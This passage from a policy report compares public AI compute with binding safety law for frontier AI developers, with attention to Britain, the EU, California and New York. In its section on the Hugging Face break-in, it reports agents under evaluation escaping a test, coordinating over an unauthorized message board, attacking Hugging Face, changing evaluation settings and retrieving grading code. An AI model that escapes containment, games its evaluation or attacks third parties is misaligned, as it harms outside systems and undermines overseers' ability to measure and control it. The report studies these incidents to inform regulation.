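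Their approach to misuse has the same limit. They distinguish monitoring how people use a model from governing how it is made, and say public AI emphasises the second. That could make the public model safer. But someone planning a cyberattack would look for the most capable model with the weakest safeguards, and could ignore the public one. Even if most people switched to public AI, a few dangerous users of private models could still do great harm. This is the main reason public AI can't replace safety regulation, however good the public system is.

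### Could a public firm discipline the private ones?

Older economic research on mixed oligopolies offers a better case for public competition as a check on market power. These are markets with a few powerful firms, where at least one, usually state-owned, pursues something other than profit. Harris and Wiens, in *Government enterprise*, described such a firm as a means of "internal regulation" of an industry. Private firms in a concentrated market hold back output to keep prices high. A public firm that aims to benefit everyone in the market keeps producing until the price falls to the cost of making its last unit, and its rivals then have to sell at that price too.

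*Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky) sets out the standard model, which De Fraja and Delbono published in 1989. All firms have the same technology, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last. The public firm produces more than any private rival, and total output is higher than in a fully private market. But the public firm also makes units that its rivals could have made more cheaply. When there are many private firms, competition already keeps prices fairly low, and this waste outweighs the benefit of the extra output. If the cost of an extra unit rises one for one with a firm's output, the benefit outweighs the waste when there are one or two private competitors, but not when there are three or more. If the cost rises faster, that threshold is higher.

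About a dozen providers already share the market for frontier models, and open-weight models give customers another way to avoid high prices. This weakens the case for public AI models as a way to keep prices down.

A public AI developer would probably also have higher costs than its rivals. *The public firm as an instrument for regulating an oligopolistic market* (Cremer, Marchand and Thisse, 1989) allows for this. *Strategic Privatization and Regulation Policy in Mixed Markets* (Claude and Hindriks, 2004) summarises its finding that, in the short run, one public firm is best if its extra cost is "not too high". In the long run, the public firm drives out the private firms and leaves a public monopoly, which is worse than a private one because its costs are higher.

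In a simple two-firm model from Poyago-Theotoky's survey, a public firm lowers the price less when its own costs are higher. Suppose that the price equals 100 minus total output and that the private firm can produce at no cost. On its own, the private firm would sell 50 units at a price of 50. If a public firm enters with a unit cost of 10, the price falls to 10 and the public firm supplies 80 of the 90 units sold. If its unit cost is 30, the price falls only to 30. At a unit cost of 50, the public firm produces nothing and the private firm behaves like a monopolist again.

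A lower price doesn't always make the country better off. In this example, when the public firm's unit cost is 30, consumers gain 1,200 from its entry but the private firm loses 1,600 in profit. The combined total rises only if that cost is below about 17.

For a middle power, though, the lost profits belong mostly to foreign shareholders. If the government counts only its own consumers, the public firm is worthwhile even at a cost of 30, as long as the 1,200 exceeds the fixed cost of setting it up. Similarly, Poyago-Theotoky reports that in a model by Lin and Matsumura, the best degree of privatisation falls as foreigners own more of the private firms. Capuano and De Feo (2009), in *Privatization in Oligopoly*, find that an inefficient public firm can be preferable to a privatised one, even after counting the economic cost of the taxes that support it. But these results concern prices and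 output, and the two-firm example leaves out the very large fixed cost of training a frontier model.

### When the public system is much weaker

The models above assume that customers see little difference between public and private products. A public AI system with far less compute would probably be worse than private ones, though perhaps free or very cheap. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar case in Chile, where local governments opened public pharmacies in 146 of 344 counties between 2015 and 2018. These pharmacies charged about a third of private prices for the same drugs, but they were farther away for most people, stocked fewer products and had longer waits.

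Eighteen months after opening, the average public pharmacy had taken only 4 per cent of private pharmacies' sales. Private pharmacies raised their prices by about 1 per cent because the customers who cared most about price had left. Even so, Atal and colleagues estimate that public pharmacies in every county would save consumers $61.5 million a year, 8.6 per cent more than the policy would cost.

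Most earlier research found that public competition lowered private prices, so the Chilean result doesn't hold everywhere. But Chile's public pharmacies could get drugs cheaply, mostly through a public body that also negotiated for hospitals and clinics. Public AI would lack that advantage, because a government buying AI chips has to compete with much larger customers for the products of a few suppliers. A weak public AI system might therefore help people who can't afford the private ones while putting little competitive pressure on the companies that sell them.

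A modest public AI laboratory could help a regulator judge whether a developer is exaggerating the cost of a safety test. *Public Firms as Regulatory and Auditing Instruments* models an industry in which the government doesn't know firms' costs but those costs are related, so a public firm gives the government information about the others. The laboratory would reveal less about private models far more advanced than its own.

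### Is public AI a waste of money?

Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks governments should use AI but not build it. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), he predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. Governments would have to bid for scarce chips and engineers against some of the richest companies in history. Politicians would fight over where to put the data centres, and whoever was in power could influence which sources the model treated as reliable.

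In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, propose that the American government both build its own data centres and models and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. Some companies would have to stay out of neighbouring markets, much as American law once stopped railways from owning the companies whose coal they carried. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would also have to serve all customers on equal terms.

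Sitaraman and Pascal expect regulation and public spending to make each other work better. With its own engineers, the government could judge contractors' offers and do the work itself if the offers were poor. Regulation would keep enough companies in the market to give the government a choice of suppliers when it did buy. They also argue that companies underinvest in safety research, and that the government needs its own models to do this research well. They concede that the American government has a poor record on political abuse, and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

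Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, responds to Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thinks they badly underestimate how hard it is for governments to hire and keep AI experts, which takes more than higher pay. He expects most of the public funding to go on duplicating infrastructure that companies already have, rather than on uses that serve the public. He also doubts the comparison with utilities, because AI developers could move to countries with lighter rules, while a power company is tied to its customers' location.

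Lockwood and Nighohossian make a strong case against a government trying to rival the leading AI laboratories. Their criticisms apply less to public computing for researchers, who need machines suited to their projects more than they need a chatbot better than OpenAI's. Lockwood praises the American government's existing supercomputing programmes, which rely on private contractors, as a decades-long success.

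Sitaraman and Pascal's combination is also harder to copy outside the United States. The US government can order an American chip maker to stay out of the cloud business, but the British or Canadian government would struggle to do so. The utility-style rules they propose deal with competition and ownership, so a country that adopted them would still need separate safety duties.

### The aims compared

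Neither policy is enough to make a country independent of foreign suppliers. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats a country's control over its AI models as the sum of two terms, one from direct spending on models and one that multiplies data capacity by compute capacity. The second term is zero if the country controls no useful data, however many chips it has. Data laws can therefore make public compute more valuable, but they are different from duties on frontier developers.

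In the table below, regulation means safety, testing and reporting duties on frontier developers, except where another rule is listed. Regulation and spending are substitutes where more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements where each makes the other more useful. "No effect" means regulation does little or nothing for the aim, so a government has to spend to achieve it.

| Aim | What regulation can do | What public compute can do | Relation |
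|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm from frontier models | Require tests and safeguards | Support testing and research | Complement; compute can't replace the law |
| Produce safety research | Give developers a reason to invest | Fund work that developers can't profit from | Complement |
| Give AI researchers access | Nothing without an access duty | Supply machines or pay for rented ones | Partial substitute with an access duty; otherwise no effect |
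| Support other science | Nothing | Run simulations of weather, climate or blood flow | No effect |
| Raise economic growth | Little directly | Support start-ups and skills | No effect |
| Reduce dependence on foreign suppliers | Require information, but not create domestic capacity | Provide some domestic capacity | Mostly no effect; data laws are a complement |
| Build public expertise | Give officials information about frontier models | Give staff practical experience | Complement |
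| Check market power | Little without utility-style rules | Compete on price, if the public system is good enough | Partial substitute with utility-style rules; otherwise no effect |

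## What would a binding law on a few developers have to contain?

Regulation can do more for safety than public compute can, but its effect depends on which companies the law covers and what it requires them to do. Legislatures have already passed three laws that cover developers of frontier models, and a British bill could borrow from any of them. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

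### Who the law covers

A law has to turn Labour's "handful of companies" into a test that companies can apply to themselves. Governments use training compute as a rough guide to a model's abilities. Developers plan their compute before a run starts, so the law can impose duties that early. A test of the abilities themselves could come too late. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then the model may have done serious harm, or someone may have stolen it.

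Compute thresholds count FLOP, the single arithmetic operations a computer performs. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest class, models with "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The EU's lighter duties, mainly on transparency and copyright, apply to models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

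A common approximation for training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, which brings the number to 6. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the parameters used.

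Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly ten times the EU's threshold but just below California's. The model would pass the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through its training. To pass California's, it would need another 1.7 trillion tokens after that training ended, or a little more post-training, which California also counts. A developer this close to the threshold could avoid the American laws by stopping training slightly early, with almost no effect on what the model can do.

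The choice of threshold affects which companies a law covers. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. Schwab and colleagues place France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold, based on estimated compute.

In the EU, a developer can contest the classification by showing that its model doesn't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This makes the EU's rule harder to evade than a fixed threshold, but less predictable for companies.

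California and New York impose their fullest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but switched to California's revenue test in its 2026 amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A revenue test exempts start-ups and university groups, but also a laboratory that has billions from investors and no product yet, or one that gives its models away.

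A law could attach its duties to the company instead of the model, for instance by covering any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. That would suit duties on security and whistleblowers, which concern how a company works rather than any one model. It would also cover experimental models that each fall below a compute threshold. On its own, though, a company test would catch large companies that train only small, harmless models. A better design would use the company test to decide who must report to the regulator and a model test to decide which models need close examination.

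### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A fixed threshold can become too low. As chips improve, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, including some well behind the frontier. Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2,000 times California's threshold, is possible by 2030. He expects governments to raise their thresholds over time so that they still cover only a few systems.

A fixed threshold can also become too high, because better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need 10²⁵ about 27 months later. California's law would then not cover an equally capable new model. Raising the threshold to keep the number of covered companies small makes this problem worse.

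Which models the law should cover depends on the danger. If the danger is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the law should cover models with that ability, however cheap they become to build. If it is the unknown abilities of the newest models, the threshold should move with the frontier. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the models in the systemic-risk class may also change as society adapts. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once companies have fixed those flaws.

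Training-compute thresholds also miss abilities that come from letting a model work on a question for longer after training. No formula for training compute can fix that, so a regulator needs the power to change the test. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary, without a new statute, and to add other indicators. The 10²⁵ threshold was still in the text in July 2026.

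### What the three laws require

The AI Act sets four duties for developers of systemic-risk models in *Article 55*. They must:

- evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A Code of Practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, report to the Commission's AI Office on each model before release and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Following the Code is voluntary, but a company that chooses not to, as Meta did in 2025, must still show the Commission that it meets its legal duties in some other adequate way.

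California relies more on disclosure. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, but the state doesn't decide whether a framework is good enough. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

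New York made a similar retreat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They also gave the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, so New York's requirements could still become more detailed than California's. The central duty on large developers is to implement, publish and follow their safety frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

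| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500m a year | Over $500m a year |
| Main approach | Test models and reduce risks | Publish safety plans and follow them | Publish safety plans and follow them |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
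| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

The EU changed the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed parts of it. Makers of AI for medical devices and toys, for example, now have until August 2028 to meet some requirements, according to the National Law Review. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the changes didn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

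The EU can fine a large developer far more than California can. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California could seek at most $1 million for each violation, far less than the cost of a frontier training run. Bad publicity might still make a company comply, but a British government that wanted its fines to matter to large developers would do better to copy the EU.

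### The ten gaps in Britain's rules

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. It also doesn't settle what happens if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

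The committee found ten gaps. The table sets each beside the closest match in the European and American laws.

| Gap in Britain | Closest match elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | The EU defines systemic risk and California defines catastrophic risk, but neither sets an acceptable level |
| No legal power to get access to models | The EU can fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation |
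| No independent check on safety claims | The EU can evaluate models, and its Code calls for outside evaluators |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | California requires risk assessments of internal use |
| No safety evidence before release | The EU requires testing; California requires a published report |
| No mandatory incident reporting | All three laws require it |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The EU can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
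| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No special rule; the general duties apply |
| Weak liability and compensation | Mostly left to other laws and the courts |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who report safety violations |

Copying one foreign law wouldn't be enough, since even the EU's would leave some gaps. The bill that Kyle described in 2024 would have done even less, since his description didn't cover compensation or whistleblowers. The clause in the cybersecurity bill covers only models that reach essential services.

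The committee doubts that any single approach will be enough and describes five that could work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting because it would cover harms that officials hadn't predicted and no specific rule mentioned. But such a duty is vague, and Hochul's complaint about New York's first version would apply to it more strongly. Britain could use the broad duty as a backstop and write specific rules for things companies can readily do, such as reporting an incident.

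### Testing before release

A developer can't show that a model is safe enough until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. As enacted, California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes serious effects on public health, security and fundamental rights. Neither definition determines whether a developer may release a model that it thinks has a one in ten thousand chance of causing such a disaster, so in practice the developer decides. The Commons committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide instead.

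Belfield wants developers to give notice before a frontier training run. That notice could later become a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, of the kind nuclear operators already have to make. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators do for rocket launches. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and the regulator could ask for more tests or safeguards before allowing its release.

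This is far stricter than any of the three laws. Companies can publish safety plans, and the state can receive them, at little cost. Approving a model requires officials who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, and probably some compute of their own. Regulation is therefore most convincing as a cheap alternative to spending when the law mainly requires disclosure, but that kind of law also controls developers least.

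Independent testing is still worth the expense, because the developer has a commercial interest in its model passing. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied have the power to act on their results. Such a body can embarrass a company into delaying a release only if the company lets it test the model and publish the results.

Testing also does little good if someone steals the model afterwards, since a thief can remove its safeguards. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2024 no AI company reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A law could require a specific level as models become more dangerous, instead of the "adequate" protection in the EU's text.

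### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most public discussion of AI law is about what happens when a company releases a model, but serious incidents can also happen during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI caused one while evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents escaped the limits of the test, communicated through an unauthorized message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

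METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also described, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), five agents that ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

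Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, about the attack in September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI and two developers disclosed unsanctioned actions by agents during testing that July, and that AISI counted nineteen such actions across ten evaluation runs.

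A law that required only safety tests before release would not have prevented the break-in, because the break-in happened during a test. It might even make such incidents more common by requiring more tests of dangerous abilities. A law that requires testing therefore also needs containment rules, and those rules should bind the government's testers as well as the companies.

The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. This is a weakness, because a new model could attack another company's computers during development, before the duties on systemic-risk models applied to it. Once the model is on the market, the developer must also deal with risks that stem from its development. According to the European Commission's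 *General FAQ*, the law also covers models that a company uses internally in processes essential to providing a product or service to others. It might therefore cover an unreleased model that a developer uses to write its commercial software, but not one that the developer only experiments with.

California's law covers internal use more fully, since the assessments that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services include it. But its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. As enacted, the definition includes loss of control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if further conditions are met. A company might not have to report a break-in that physically hurt nobody.

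This gap will matter more if companies keep their best models in-house for longer before releasing them. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". Burnham read this to MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If an unreleased model is doing much of a company's research, a check just before public release comes too late to control it.

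### Reporting, whistleblowers and liability

A regulator outside the company needs other ways to learn about problems, and incident reporting is the simplest. California's law, as enacted, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, and the EU's Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

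Research that Schwab and colleagues cite found three shortcomings in both the EU's and California's systems. Neither system adds up related incidents that are individually too small to report, requires reports of near misses, or lets anyone escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and the Hugging Face agents might have drawn attention earlier if OpenAI had been required to report smaller escapes. Narayan said in October 2026 that he wanted near misses covered, so Britain could end up ahead of the EU and California on this point.

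Companies may still fail to notice an incident or choose to hide it. Whistleblower protection helps when they hide it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, describes stronger protection for employees who report AI safety violations. Such protection is practical for a government with few inspectors, because the company's own staff already understand the systems. British protection would do less for an engineer in San Francisco, who would mostly depend on American law.

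Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even where officials lack information. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital or small business usually can't inspect a model or negotiate its contract. The developer is best able to prevent harm that starts in the model, so the law should make the developer pay for it.

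Courts don't always need an AI law to hold a developer liable for harm. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

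### The power to halt

The law must give someone the power to stop a developer when the risks are most severe. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and can make any fix the developer offers binding. A developer that ignores a request risks large fines under Article 101. California's law gives officials no similar power.

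A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. The power to halt an open-weight model therefore has to apply before publication, which is why the Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap. The same reasoning supports a power to pause training or internal use, since a model may already be able to do damage at those stages. The Article 93 powers cover general-purpose models, so the exclusion of research models limits them too.

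### Is it too early, and who would suffer?

The British government's usual reason for waiting is that it would rather regulate how people use AI. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan favoured this approach for the "vast majority" of AI systems. This makes sense for most AI, since a hospital regulator understands a diagnostic tool better than an AI regulator would. But as Schwab and colleagues argue, looking at any single application doesn't reveal a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face attack didn't involve a customer.

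Some ministers also fear that rules would slow growth. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that Britain "fears impeding growth and points to Europe", in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). She noted that even the Trump administration had just issued an order compelling developers to submit new frontier models for review. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents California's approach as an answer to the fear of premature rules. The state starts with structured transparency and builds the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. I̶n̶d̶e̶e̶d̶,

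 a government that puts off incident reporting until it has better evidence is putting off one of the main ways to get it. The objection carries more weight against detailed technical standards, which could be obsolete within a year.

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, is more pessimistic. He thinks the AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that countries without such developers should focus on how people deploy AI. The 2026 delays did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which weakens part of his case. But the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too soon to know whether it will fine a large American company.

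Open-weight models raise a harder problem. Researchers and small firms value being able to study and adapt these models without a developer's permission. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) reproduces a debate in which a member of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned against policies that limit open-source AI or exclude innovative smaller players. But the committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. A compute threshold reconciles the two aims for most open-weight models, which are too small to reach it.

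The largest open models remain difficult to regulate. Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes no exception for a model that its developer gives away, but the developer can't withdraw the model later or monitor how strangers use their copies. Requiring stronger evidence of safety before release is reasonable, though it may keep some models closed. A British rule would also do little about a model that a Chinese company has already put online.

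The burden on smaller firms is easier to limit. Belfield argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that they do so only once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of their development spending. The revenue tests in California and New York also protect start-ups. In the EU, a business that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider only in exceptional cases. A threshold that nobody updates is a greater risk to small firms, because cheaper computing would gradually bring them under rules meant for OpenAI and Google.

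## What would the regulator need, including its own computing power?

A legal duty to test frontier models is of little use if nobody outside the company can check the results. A regulator would need access to the models, specialists who can design tests, and enough compute to run those tests. Britain already has much of this in AISI, so AISI's resources give a rough idea of what a regulator would cost.

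### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute through the AIRR and the exascale programme, but it shares those machines with the rest of British science, so its own use is worth less than that. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October, nearly two years of its existing budget.

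The regulator may find it harder to recruit skilled staff than to secure funding. AISI pays less than AI companies do, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. Several of its leaders came from the industry, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

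A regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, so it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. In her September letter for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah said Matt Clifford had a clear conflict of interest. Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder. The stakes would be higher at a regulator, because it could delay a product worth billions, while ARIA only awards grants.

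Private firms could do some of the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing companies and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Developers could then pay certified firms for routine tests. The regulator would still need its own experts to judge the results, as well as lawyers and inspectors to enforce the rules.

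### How a test uses compute

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of their tests, "The Last Ones", shows how such testing uses computing power.

For this test, evaluators first build a simulated company network of about 20 machines for the agent to work in. Completing the 32-step route through it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The test software sends the model a description of the goal, and the model replies with a command. The software runs the command in the simulated network and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. This loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit, in this case 100 million tokens.

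A regulator has to run each test more than once, because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, a single attempt will miss the danger 90 per cent of the time. Ten attempts, the number AISI and CAISI made, will all fail 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and thirty will all fail about 4 per cent of the time.

When evaluators test a closed model, they exchange text with it while it runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. They therefore need few or no AI chips, but they do need ordinary servers for the simulated network, the test software and the records. AISI publishes its test software, Inspect, for free, and several other national institutes use it.

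Testing a model on the developer's own systems is cheap, but the developer may be able to see the test questions, which matters if they contain secret information about weapons. The public version of a model may also refuse dangerous tasks, so measuring its full abilities requires a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply. The evaluators could ask for a copy of the weights instead, but then they would have to protect an extremely valuable file from theft.

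An open-weight model can run entirely on the government's machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If each takes up one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the government would need at least 35 of them just to hold the model.

The training formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much compute a test uses. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, instead of the 6 needed in training. For the earlier example of a model with 400 billion active parameters, an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens takes:

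2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training that model took 1.2 million times as much computation. An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 56 hours for the attempt, and 56 chips would need about an hour if the work could be divided perfectly. The true figure could be higher because long runs add work, or lower because software can avoid repeating work.

The regulator's machines must also be well isolated, in case an agent breaks out of a test. Woodward and Rogoyski note that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model.

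### What the Kimi K3 assessment found

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the joint results on 23 July.

Besides the simulated network, the evaluators used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is an attack that can run any code on the victim's computer.

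| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, but on one attempt it still took over a small, badly defended simulated network without human help. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. The evaluators also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the public versions would be less likely to help an attacker.

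A government can learn a lot from a test like this, and for an open-weight model it doesn't need the developer's permission. But the evaluators worked before the weights were public, and because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their tests. The AI Security Institute planned to run its usual set of tests once it could get the weights. Moonshot later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

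A government with the weights can repeat tests as often as it likes, keep its questions secret and find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards. It still can't see how the company trained the model or what else the company is developing. In July, neither AISI nor CAISI could have made Moonshot wait, even if the results had been much worse.

### The cost to the state and to the companies

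A full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 with the best model of early 2026, according to figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models a year on 200 tasks each, with ten attempts per task with the safeguards on and ten with them off. At £65 each, those 80,000 attempts would cost £5.2 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most tasks would be much shorter than a full network attack.

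A national supercomputer costs far more. If Edinburgh's £750 million machine lasts six years, it will cost £125 million a year, excluding staff and electricity.

| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Running the tests in the example | £5m |
| AISI's regular budget | £66m |
| Edinburgh's supercomputer, purchase price spread over six years | £125m |
| Planned investment in the AIRR in 2029 | Over £300m |

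Even at twice the cost of AISI, a full regulator would cost about as much as this one machine. The two serve different aims, so comparing their costs doesn't show which is better value.

The cost of testing could rise quickly. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that frontier models could reliably handle ever longer cyber tasks. Since late 2024, the length they could manage had doubled every five months. If the cost per attempt rose at the same rate, the £5.2 million would become about £145 million after two years. The cost will probably rise more slowly, because a task that takes a human longer doesn't always take a model proportionally more compute, and chips are getting cheaper to use. But evaluators also have to keep inventing harder tests. According to Constantin, two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

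The direct costs to the companies are small, as Belfield argues. If a developer assigned 100 people to compliance at a generous $1 million each, including overheads, the total of $100 million would be 0.2 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

Delay would cost developers more. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a training run loses sales every week it waits for approval, and a competitor may release first. A regulator with too few staff or chips would take longer, so saving public money on the regulator could raise the cost to industry. Fixed deadlines would help, provided the regulator could ask for more time if it found something alarming.

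### Access that depends on goodwill

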